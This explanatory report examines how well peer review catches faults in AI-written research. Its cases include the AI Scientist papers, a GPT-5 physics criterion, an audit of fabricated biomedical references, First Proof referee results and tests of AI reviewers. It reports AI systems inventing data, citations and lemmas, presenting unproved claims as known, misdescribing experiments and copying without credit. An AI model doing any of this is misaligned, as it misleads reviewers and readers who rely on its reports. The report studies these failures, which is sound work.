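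Some reviewers may have missed faults in a paper because the journal's review form didn't ask about them. For a survey in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, Dorothy Lebeau and colleagues wrote to the editors of 119 clinical journals. Nearly all who replied rated criteria such as the validity of the data as highly important when deciding whether to publish. But only 33% of the forms they gave to reviewers covered study design, 42% covered statistics and 7% covered the assessment of measurements.

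The objection is fair for fraud, because reviewers usually cannot see the evidence that would expose it. But biased randomisation and unsupported conclusions can be found in the paper itself, and a reader who misses them is poorly placed to judge whether the paper is plausible. Smith also points out that some of the errors the BMJ planted were in interpretation, which Greenhalgh considers the reviewer's job.

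Reviewers who judge plausibility can also be misled by papers that are coherent but ungrounded. Trusting authors to have done the work is reasonable when very few of them invent results, but it is riskier with AI research systems, because models made up missing data in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

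## What happened when people reviewed papers written by AI?

The best-documented cases involve The AI Scientist, a research system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in 2024. It does machine learning research, where a whole experiment can run on a computer, and reviews its own papers. Sakana AI puts the cost at about $15 a paper.

### The first AI Scientist

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked it to find ways to save energy in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They gave it a working program, a set of film ratings and two starting ideas. The system, running on GPT-4o, added ten ideas and classed all twelve as novel, although several were well known.

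In the evaluation mentioned earlier, coding errors stopped five of the twelve experiments, and four of the seven manuscripts had wrong or invented numbers. A careful reader could have found some of the faults. One manuscript had the placeholder "Conclusions Here" instead of a conclusion, and others had missing figures or repeated sections. Another described an algorithm as energy-saving, although it only cut training time from 116 seconds to 115 and used more memory.

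Other faults were visible only in the code. Researchers often test a model by splitting their data into parts and training once for each part, leaving that part out. One of the starting ideas was to save energy by adjusting the number of training rounds. The plan was to try 2 to 5 rounds, but the system's code always used 2, and the system never reran the standard method for comparison. The new method appeared to perform better than the standard one, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design.

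The system's own AI reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but it didn't mention any of the faults that Beel and colleagues considered most serious. It also recommended rejecting nine of ten human-written papers, though human reviewers had accepted half of the ten, so its rejections were weak evidence that a paper was bad.

Beel and colleagues compare the manuscripts to the work of a student rushing to meet a deadline. They expect a reputable conference would reject the manuscripts, but an instructor who did not check the code might pass them. The evaluation covered one topic and one dataset, and GPT-4o is long out of date, so the failure rates are a poor guide to newer systems.

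### A paper that passed at a workshop

Sakana AI and its academic partners then built The AI Scientist-v2, which writes code from scratch and explores many versions of an experiment in parallel. In 2025, with the organisers' consent, they submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomes negative results. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing such papers.

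One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as planned, before the organisers made a final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could still have rejected it. The later journal account, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the organisers would in all likelihood have accepted it.

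The paper is about whether neural networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system trained networks on arithmetic expressions and added a penalty to limit how much their internal representations changed from one symbol to the next. The penalty was supposed to help, but the system reported that it made no significant difference and sometimes hindered training.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the developers' own review found serious faults. The code showed that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. A network can answer a repeated example from memory, so the test was a poor measure of how well the networks handled new combinations and could have hidden a real benefit of the penalty.

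The paper also described its method misleadingly. The code applied the penalty to the *embeddings*, the numbers that represent each symbol as it enters the network, but readers could easily think it applied to the *hidden states*, the network's running memory of its input. One workshop reviewer, whose report the developers published, summarised the method as penalising large changes in the hidden state and called the idea interesting, so part of the praise was for an experiment the system had not run.

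Some faults were visible without the code. One caption described a graph incorrectly, and another graph contradicted the text by showing one type of network clearly outperforming another. The paper also credited the LSTM, the kind of network it used, to a 2016 textbook instead of the researchers who introduced it in 1997. According to the developers' summary, the reviewers mainly asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should work, and for tests on more tasks and types of network. A paper could meet all of these reasonable requests and still have overlapping data.

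### How people selected the papers

People chose which papers to submit but did not edit their code, figures or text. The system generated about forty ideas in two batches, and the developers picked three. They ran each idea several times and submitted the manuscript they judged best in "overall coherence and scientific quality". Lu and colleagues also list whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was correct. Whichever criteria mattered most, the selection did not exclude the paper with the overlapping data.

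Choosing the most coherent of several drafts makes coherence weaker evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 90% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones are coherent, a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose that the developers run each idea five times independently, and that the five papers are either all sound or all unsound. At least one will be coherent almost every time if they are sound, and 83% of the time if they are unsound. If the developers submit a coherent paper whenever they have one, the ratio falls to about 1.2. A reviewer who sees only the submitted paper can't tell that the ratio has fallen.

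The workshop also accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had had that chance of acceptance, at least one would have got in 97% of the time. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three accepted at such a venue. The developers concluded that none of the papers was good enough for the main ICLR conference, which accepted 32% of submissions that year.

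It is unclear whether this was the first AI-written paper to pass peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a preprint of the Nature article, calls it the first, but the article itself calls it only an example. The Autoscience Institute says that ICLR workshops had already accepted papers by its system.

Another company, Intology, said that a paper by its system, Zochi, had passed peer review at a more selective venue, the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. However, Scientific American reports that people verified the results before submission and communicated with the reviewers. Such verification can catch faults that reviewers cannot see in the text, so we can infer little from the acceptance about how Zochi's unchecked papers would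 do.

### A physics test that measures something else

Late in 2025, the physicist Stephen Hsu published a paper in Physics Letters B and announced that its main idea had come from GPT-5. He was open about how he had used AI, and OpenAI executives promoted the paper as an example of what AI could do for science. Unlike the AI Scientist papers, it had a human author who knew the field.

The paper is about whether quantum mechanics must be linear. In the standard theory, a system that can be in state A or state B can also be in a combination of the two, and the combination evolves as the sum of what A and B would each do alone. Physicists have long wondered whether the true law might be slightly nonlinear. Any such law would have to agree with relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so its predictions must not depend on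 which observer's version is used. GPT-5 proposed a criterion for whether a nonlinear theory meets this requirement.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, argues in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the criterion detects whether the theory's *Hamiltonian* is local, not whether the theory is linear. The Hamiltonian determines how a state changes over time, and it is local if it contains no direct influence between distant places. If he is right, a nonlinear theory could pass the test and still conflict with relativity.

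Oppenheim credits the correct criterion to Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski, who identified it thirty-five years earlier. The problem is that nonlinear laws can allow signals to travel faster than light. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of a pair of entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked. Alice's choice of measurement determines which set of possible states Bob's particle is in. In standard quantum mechanics, all these sets give Bob the same statistics, so he can't tell what she chose. But a nonlinear law can make the sets evolve differently, so Bob could learn her choice instantly from his own measurements.

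A derivation can be correct at every step and still prove something about the wrong property, much as an experiment can differ from its description. A reader who checks only whether each line follows from the last won't notice this, and even an expert may need some time to see it. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, writes in *Theoretical Physics Slop* that Oppenheim realised "after a while" that the paper was nonsense.

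Hsu used a method he calls "Generate-Verify", in which one model proposes an idea and a second model checks it. Kajuri explains in *AI's First Physics Paper* that the models repeat this for a few rounds, and that if they come to agree, the idea is probably good. But Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes. The journal also accepted Hsu's paper, so its review did not catch the problem either.

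In The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, Hsu compares working with AI to collaborating with a "brilliant but unreliable genius" and warns that even experts can miss its mistakes. That warning is fair, but it doesn't answer Oppenheim's technical objection. Physicists also propose mistaken criteria without AI, so we can't conclude from this one case that GPT-5 made the error more likely.

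In *We are in the era of Science Slop*, a blog post about the paper, Oppenheim suggests one reason mathematicians have taken up AI faster than physicists. Mathematicians can hope to check a model's output with a proof assistant such as Lean, but physicists have mostly had to check it themselves.

In a project reported by the Harvard Gazette (2026), four physicists, one of whom also worked for OpenAI, checked a proof written by AI. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer to a problem in theoretical physics, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in a 12-hour run. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. The models divided the work much as they did in Hsu's method, but here the physicists had a proof to check and did not rely on the second model's approval.

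### Invented references

Most faults in published papers are found by examining one paper at a time. Invented references are easier to count because software can search for the cited works. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a large audit of this kind as a letter to The Lancet. It covered 2,471,758 biomedical papers from an open-access archive, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026, regardless of whether people or AI had written them.

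CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the screening worked:

1. The software extracted about 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one article in the main biomedical database.
2. It looked up the record for each number and compared it with the details given in the paper, such as the title.
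3. If they did not match, a series of filters removed false alarms, such as abbreviated titles. One of the filters was a language model.
4. It searched for the remaining references in four databases, including Google Scholar. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of them contained it, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but had a different number.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. This is only about one reference in 24,000, but the rate rose steeply.

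| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last three months) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The last column rises faster partly because some papers contain several fabricated references. In one 2025 paper about a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references that the software could check were invented. The invented references fitted the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists as authors and had plausible dates. Such a list is coherent with the paper, and a reviewer who knows the field may find the names reassuring.

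At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

### How reliable the count is

About 91% of the references that the screening classed as fabricated really were. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 360 of the 4,046 were false alarms. Spread evenly over all the papers, they would add about 1.5 per 10,000 in every period, far too few to explain the rise. But Ella Flemyng, of the medical research organisation Cochrane, points out in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the team validated its approach on only 500 records and gave few details of its methods.

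The team did not measure the true positive rate, the share of all fabricated references that the screening catches, which Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists among the audit's limitations. The rate could be low, because the team excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An article that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another article's. The excluded references may therefore contain many more fabrications. A Retraction Watch reader made this argument in a comment, and described a materials science paper outside the audit with at least nine invented references, one of them by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

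The audit also could not detect when a real source did not support the claim citing it. It would have passed ChatGPT's citation of Guth's Proposition 9.1, since Guth's paper exists. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations are the bigger problem. He also criticised the audit for not separating references that a paper's conclusions depend on from those that matter less. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz thinks many of these were honest mistakes by authors who did not check what an AI tool had written.

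### Who or what invented the references

The software compared references with databases, which can't distinguish a reference invented by a person from one invented by a language model. The rise fits the spread of AI writing tools, but Topaz and colleagues also mention other possible explanations, including changes in which journals the archive covers and *paper mills*, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality papers. For example, the same two people were core authors on eleven papers in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers had 15 fabricated references between them, on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills could also use language models, so both may have contributed to the rise.

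The timing is only rough evidence. The team argues that language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and papers take 100 to 200 days to get published, so papers written with the models' help would appear from mid-2024. But a paper submitted in January 2023 could have appeared by that summer, and the rate stayed flat throughout 2023. The explanation works if most authors took about a year to start using the models, which is plausible, but the audit has no data on who used them.

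Topaz told Lin Zichen, in *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (2026), that he had used an AI tool to polish a commentary and had checked all the references because he knew such tools invent them. He still missed a false reference that the tool had added, and a journal editor questioned it.

### Why nobody knows how often such papers pass

The workshop case shows that a paper written entirely by AI can earn passing scores despite a serious fault in its experiment, even when reviewers know that some submissions come from AI. But it gives almost no information about how often this happens. With one success in three attempts, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 91%, and it applies only to papers chosen in the same way. The developers say they wanted to find out whether at least one paper could pass, not what fraction would.

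The Zochi and Hsu papers are even less useful for estimating an acceptance rate, because people heard about them only after they had been accepted, and a company has little reason to announce a rejection.

The reference audit covers far more papers, but all of them had already been published, so it doesn't show how many papers with invented references the journals rejected. The 2,810 affected papers could be the only ones submitted, or they could be what remained of about 28,000 submissions after reviewers and editors rejected nine out of ten.

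To measure how strongly acceptance indicates that a paper is sound, researchers would have to submit an unselected sample of a system's papers, check the code and data behind each one, and compare the acceptance rates of the sound and unsound papers. This would give reviewers a lot of extra work. Sakana AI submitted only three papers partly to limit that work, and the main ICLR conference now prohibits purely AI-written submissions.

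## Where do AI-written proofs go wrong, and do expert readers notice?

Mathematicians have come close to running such an experiment on proofs. First Proof, the project that set the problem about four-dimensional boxes, gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Since June 2026 it has run the systems itself, sent every answer to expert referees and published the results, including the failures. According to Nature, the June test was the first to combine research-level problems that were absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

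### February: ten lemmas and no referees

In *First Proof* (2026), eleven mathematicians posed ten questions from their own unpublished work and kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could attempt the questions. The questions were lemmas, minor theorems that help to prove larger ones. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the team's own trials, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only two were correct. A proof nearly identical to one of those two already existed.

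The answers from AI companies took longer to judge. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that six of the company's ten answers had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of them. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company then said that at least five were probably correct and that one it had been confident about was wrong. Google's system appeared to solve six, though Howlett reports that experts disagreed about one. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, estimated that the models had together solved perhaps eight problems, but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

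OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that for some problems the company posted the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people. Its researchers also passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. Changes to formatting and style can make a proof look more professional without making it more correct.

The organisers had planned to use an online message board to sort the good answers from the bad. According to Harvard FAS, they found some answers nearly impossible to vet that way and decided to recruit referees.

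### June: 39 answers and thirty referees

The second batch consisted of ten problems that the contributing mathematicians could solve in at most eight pages. The organisers first tried candidate problems on several public models and discarded two that were too close to known results. None of those models solved any of the remaining ten, so the test probably overstates how often AI systems fail on ordinary lemmas.

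The four systems each had 24 hours and no human help. They produced 39 answers, because a technical fault cost ProofCouncil one. Two or three referees gave each anonymous answer one of four grades:

- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining complaints are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors, which are easy to correct.
- *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but a flaw needs significant work.
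- *Reject*: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to ask whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. The first two grades counted as a pass.

| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
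| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA's system | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton's system | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer, and 17 of the 39 answers passed. Princeton's team reported that a technical fault corrupted parts of its run. Excluding the answers from Princeton's system, 16 of 29 passed.

ProofCouncil solved Problem 5, about an equation with random noise, with a proof that differed from the human one and gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

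Five of the 19 rejected answers contained a warning that they were incomplete, so readers did not have to discover this themselves. Referees did most of their work on the answers without such a warning.

### Detail in the wrong places

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the referees repeatedly noted that the answers tended to work through routine steps in meticulous detail but pass quickly over the hardest ones. At the crucial point, an answer might appeal to "standard arguments" or cite a paper that does not contain the result.

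ChatGPT's answer to Problem 10, about infinite-dimensional algebras, did not prove the main technical result that its strategy needed. It cited a paper instead, without explaining how to apply it. One referee wrote that the strategy does work, but that filling the gap takes significant further argument and is by no means routine.

ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 depended on the claim that a certain equation describes a nested family of combinatorial objects. The answer presented this as a known fact and gave two citations, but one proved it only in a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees think the claim is probably true, but nobody seems to have published a proof, and they agreed that finding one would take substantial work.

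Princeton's system made more basic mistakes. On Problem 10, it invented a definition of the property it was supposed to prove and credited that definition to a paper published before anyone had defined the property for algebras of that kind. On Problem 1, it tried to prove the opposite of what is true, added an unnecessary condition, and devoted most of its answer to verifying that condition.

Some correct answers explained easy steps in too much detail, so a reader could not have used excess detail to tell good answers from bad ones. UCLA's answer to Problem 9, for example, was correct but explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. All four answers to Problem 7 passed, although they explained standard facts at length and left out some of the less standard arguments.

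Those routine steps are likely to be the easiest for a language model to write, since textbooks and papers contain so many examples of them. Their quality is therefore little evidence that the step without precedent is correct. Readers may naturally take them as a sign of care, because a human author who checks trivial identities has probably also checked the central step, where most of the work went.

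Spot checks don't help much either. If a proof has 100 steps and one lacks justification, a reader who checks 20 at random has only a 20% chance of finding it. Specialists do better because they know which part should be difficult and can check it first. For example, the contributors of Problem 8 wrote in advance that an AI system would find it easier to construct the required map than to verify that it worked. None of the four systems gave a complete proof.

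Wrong citations were a more useful warning. The referees flagged a wrong, irrelevant or invented citation in at least ten of the 22 answers that failed, but also in at least three of the 17 that passed. Missing citations were common even in correct proofs. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, sometimes almost line by line. Two of them did not cite the paper, and the third cited it only as background for a different part of the proof. The editors say they would have treated this as plagiarism in a human submission, but it did not make the proofs wrong.

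### Problem 3: two lemmas that nobody had proved

Problem 3, by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, shows how the pattern works in a case where a reader can follow most of the mathematics. Take some weights w₁, …, wₘ, none of them negative, that add up to 1. Toss a coin for each weight, with probability p of heads, and add up the weights whose coins land heads. The total is p on average. The question is for which values of p the chance of reaching that average is always at least p, whatever the weights:

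Pr[w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ ≥ p] ≥ p,

where vᵢ is 1 if coin i lands heads and 0 if it lands tails.

Values of p above 1/3 are easy to settle:

- If p is between 1/2 and 1, use two weights of 1/2. The total reaches p only if both coins land heads. This has probability p², which is less than p, so the inequality fails.
- If p is between 1/3 and 1/2, use three weights of 1/3. At least two coins must land heads, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. This is also less than p. For example, it is 0.352 when p is 0.4.
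- If p is exactly 1/2, heads and tails are interchangeable, so the total is at least 1/2 at least half the time and the inequality holds.
- If p is 1, every coin lands heads and the inequality holds.

The hard range is from 0 to 1/3. Milojević and Sudakov's main idea was to connect this range with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old and only partly proved. It states that if n numbers have a sum of at least zero, and n is at least 4k, then at least a share k/n of the groups of k numbers also have a sum of at least zero. If n weights add up to 1 and we subtract 1/n from each, a group of k has a sum of at least zero exactly when its original weights add up to at least k/n. With p = k/n, the conjecture is therefore almost the same as Problem 3, but it is about random groups of a fixed size instead of coin tosses.

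Milojević and Sudakov used a partial result on the conjecture to prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that proving it up to 1/3 may be about as hard as proving the whole conjecture.

The answers from UCLA's system (submission B) and ChatGPT (submission C) seemed to take a much shorter route. Each relied on two lemmas. The first compared the weighted total with an equally weighted average of coin tosses, which is easier to analyse. The second estimated the chance that such an average reaches its expected value. Both answers presented the lemmas as results from the literature, and neither supplied a valid derivation.

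The referees did not find the lemmas in the cited papers, so they checked whether the lemmas might still be true. They constructed an explicit counterexample to the comparison lemma in UCLA's answer, which meant that a better citation could not repair the proof. ChatGPT's version cited its lemma as known, but the lemma would have been a major result. The referees noticed that even a slightly weaker statement would be a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open and probably at least as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture.

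The rest of the mathematics was mostly sound. UCLA's answer handled the easy values of p correctly, and ChatGPT's deduction from its two lemmas appeared correct. A reader who accepted the lemmas would have had little reason to object to the rest of that proof.

ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem passed because it claimed less. It gave correct counterexamples for the values above 1/3 and proved the inequality for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k. It also proved the inequality for p = 2/k when k is at least 6, which the referees thought was new. It missed the link to the conjecture, so it did not find the result for very small p. Princeton's system also proved the case p = 1/k, by copying a published argument without credit, but claimed that the inequality holds for no other value of p except 0. ProofCouncil's result for p = 2/7 disproves this.

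### How far the referees agreed

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists every referee's recommendation from the June test. For 38 of the 39 answers, all the referees agreed on whether the answer should pass. The exception was UCLA's answer to Problem 7, for which two referees asked for minor revisions and one asked for major revisions. All three agreed that the arguments were correct but the writing was not fit to publish. The editors passed it, in line with their rule that bad exposition alone should not fail a correct proof.

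Referees disagreed more about how badly an answer had failed. Two of the three referees wanted major revisions to ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8, because they thought its missing fact was probably true. The third wanted to reject it, and after some debate the editors did. The two referees of ProofCouncil's partial answer to Problem 4 were also split between major revisions and rejection.

Closer reading sometimes resolved doubts about an answer. A referee questioned a step in UCLA's solution to Problem 2, but further analysis showed that the step followed directly from a formula in linear algebra textbooks. An unexplained step can therefore be a fatal gap or something the author should have looked up, and an expert may need some time to tell which.

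These referees seem to have done much better than the journal reviewers in the planted-error studies, who missed about two-thirds of the major errors. But these referees had several advantages. The problem's contributor had suggested them as specialists, they had set aside two days, and the editors had told them to prioritize correctness. Their reports also compare the AI answers with the human solutions, which journal referees would not have.

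The referees may have missed errors even where they agreed. They could ask one another to clarify points of mathematics, so their verdicts were not fully independent. Nobody planted errors in the answers either, so the share of errors that all the referees missed is unknown. They did notice that ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5 confused "everywhere" with "almost everywhere", a mistake that the editors say a non-expert would have had trouble isolating.

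### What the reading cost

Thirty experts working for two days is about 60 working days, or a day and a half for each of the 39 answers. ChatGPT's answers cost about $12 each to produce.

After judging an answer, experts may still have to rewrite it. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10, which took a correct approach, and that only a few specialists could understand it as written. UCLA's answer to Problem 1 was correct, but it was so pedantic in places that the referees struggled to follow the argument.

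The third batch, in October 2026, followed the same plan with five systems, thirty reviewers and another two days of reading. Reviewers now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5. A system that submitted nothing scored 0.

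The negative scores discourage the kind of guessing that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because a system now gains by answering only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Siege, an Anthropic system that uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the ten problems. This halved the number of answers a referee had to read, but two of the five it gave were still wrong.

### When more of the proofs are right

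ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten October problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. MerLean, another academic system, solved four. Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, and First Proof (2026) reports major errors in all of Humanize's submissions. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

OpenAI's model answered roughly five in ten problems correctly in June and seven in ten in October, though the problems differed between batches. If its right and wrong answers are equally polished, polish is no evidence that an answer is right (its likelihood ratio is 1). A polished answer is then about 50% likely to be right in June and 70% in October, only because the model has improved.

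In October, knowing which system wrote a proof was a far better guide to whether it was correct than anything about the prose, because one system had a success rate of nine in ten and another had zero in ten. Someone who reads many polished proofs and finds that most are correct may come to trust the polish itself, and then trust polished proofs from a source that doesn't deserve it.

A system's success rate also depends on the kind of problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. These results are not directly comparable with those from First Proof, because this test required proofs that a computer could check and its problems had no known solutions. Even so, a reader who expected GPT-6 Astra to be right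 70% of the time, as it was on First Proof, would greatly overestimate its success on open problems of this kind. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that announced successes are "a numerator without a denominator", since nobody reports how many attempts failed.

In June, very bad writing was still a sign that a proof might be wrong. Some of the rejected answers from Princeton's system contained sentences that the referees could not parse, and one referred to evaluating a "ring at a vector space". But Problems 6 and 8 had shown that a badly written proof can be right and a clear one can be wrong. By October, bad exposition was a weaker warning. Nine in ten of ProofCouncil's answers were correct, but about a third of its answers had negative average scores for exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, so at least three of its correct answers did not.

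Rising accuracy also changes what a day of refereeing achieves. Suppose referees accept every correct proof, catch 80% of the wrong ones, and take a day and a half to review each proof.

| Share of proofs that are right | Wrong proofs among those accepted | Expert time per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 6 | about 4 days |
| 90% | 1 in 46 | about 19 days |

Accepted proofs become much more reliable, but each error takes almost five times as much work to find. Referees may well be tempted to skim, and editors to skip review.

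Relying on unreviewed proofs would be risky because mathematicians build on one another's results. If a theorem depends on ten unreviewed lemmas, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are. The number of wrong proofs can also grow even as accuracy improves. Going from 100 proofs at 50% accuracy to 1,000 at 90% would double the number of wrong ones, from 50 to 100.

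### Who will read them all?

Litt worries that mathematics is not ready for this, and told Howlett that the profession's institutions "are not adapting to what's coming down the line". He thinks AI proofs are also harder to check than students' work, because students try to avoid mistakes, whereas a crucial mistake in an AI proof may be hidden in a long, tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid said the difficulty of checking proofs was one of the main lessons of the first round.

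The refereeing load has grown since then. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI announced a large collection of new results from an unreleased model. A partial catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists 188 papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields. According to OpenAI's notes, the papers are at different stages of verification, and some of the results without a computer-checked proof "could have issues". At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per answer, refereeing the 188 papers would take nearly 300 working days. It would probably take longer, because First Proof's problems had short solutions and its referees could compare the answers with a human proof.

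OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release and promised to improve the citations and exposition in future. Better citations would save referees a lot of searching, if the cited papers contain what the proofs need. Proof assistants can do much of the checking if someone has translated the argument into a formal language.

Litt imagines a library that holds every possible proof, all written by superintelligent machines, and argues that mathematicians would be thrilled to explore it, because their job is already "to try to understand things". On this view, some of the time experts spend reading AI proofs goes to understanding mathematics rather than checking for errors. But a correct proof does not always help a reader understand why a theorem is true. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 6 passed as essentially flawless and followed the same general strategy as the human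 one, but a referee said it had "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

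## Do AI reviewers catch what human reviewers miss?

Experts don't have time to referee every AI-written paper and proof, so editors may want to give some of the reading to AI reviewers, language models that criticise or score a manuscript. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) tested whether such reviewers notice when a paper's conclusions no longer follow from its results. Checking this doesn't require the data or the code, so an AI reviewer that sees only the text has most of what it needs.

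### One broken link in a sound paper

Dycke and Gurevych started with 133 papers from leading conferences on AI and language technology. They treat a paper's reasoning as a chain: the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a finding. GPT-4o-mini extracted this chain from each paper, broke one link and edited the text to match. It did this in three ways:

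- It made a finding claim too much, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition. A speech system that had beaten certain kinds of rival now beat "all existing models".
- It added an invented result to a conclusion. A paper that reported a 5% gain in accuracy now mentioned a 7% gain as well.
- It weakened a result but left the conclusion alone. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

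This produced 391 faulty versions. Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, passive sentences, small grammatical mistakes or a different layout. Twelve AI reviewers, most of them built on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek or Phi-4, then reviewed the originals and the altered versions.

The researchers compared each review of an altered paper with the same reviewer's review of the original, using the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. A reviewer that notices broken reasoning should become harsher about the faulty versions than about the harmless ones. None of the twelve reviewers showed a statistically significant difference between the two on any of the three measures.

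The test was sensitive enough to detect a competent reviewer. Dycke and Gurevych simulated one by adding a comment about the fault to an existing review and lowering the score. The gap between the simulated reviewer's reactions to faulty and harmless edits was 1.70 times the usual spread of reactions to harmless edits, compared with 0.13 times for the best real reviewer.

Some of the faults may have been too slight to deserve a reaction. Three researchers who checked a sample thought about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about which ones. The study also had no human reviewers for comparison, and people may not have done well either, since most of Baxt's reviewers missed a fault of this kind.

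The AI reviews were also inconsistent. In a sample of 48 papers, Dycke and Gurevych compared each AI reviewer's points about the original paper with its points about a copy that had only harmless edits, such as changes to spelling and layout. Depending on the reviewer, only 27% to 57% of all the points appeared in both reviews.

### Newer models and planted errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested much stronger models. They took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all posted after the models' training data ended, and planted 357 errors in them. Some were subtle, such as a change in the second decimal place, and others were blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. No copy contained more than four. The reviewers included Skepthical, the team's own system, which opens the cited papers and checks calculations with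 code.

The table shows the share of planted errors that four of the reviewers found in the astrophysics papers. The first three reviewers are single models given the same long list of instructions.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% |
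| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors and Skepthical 77%, a difference that could be due to chance.

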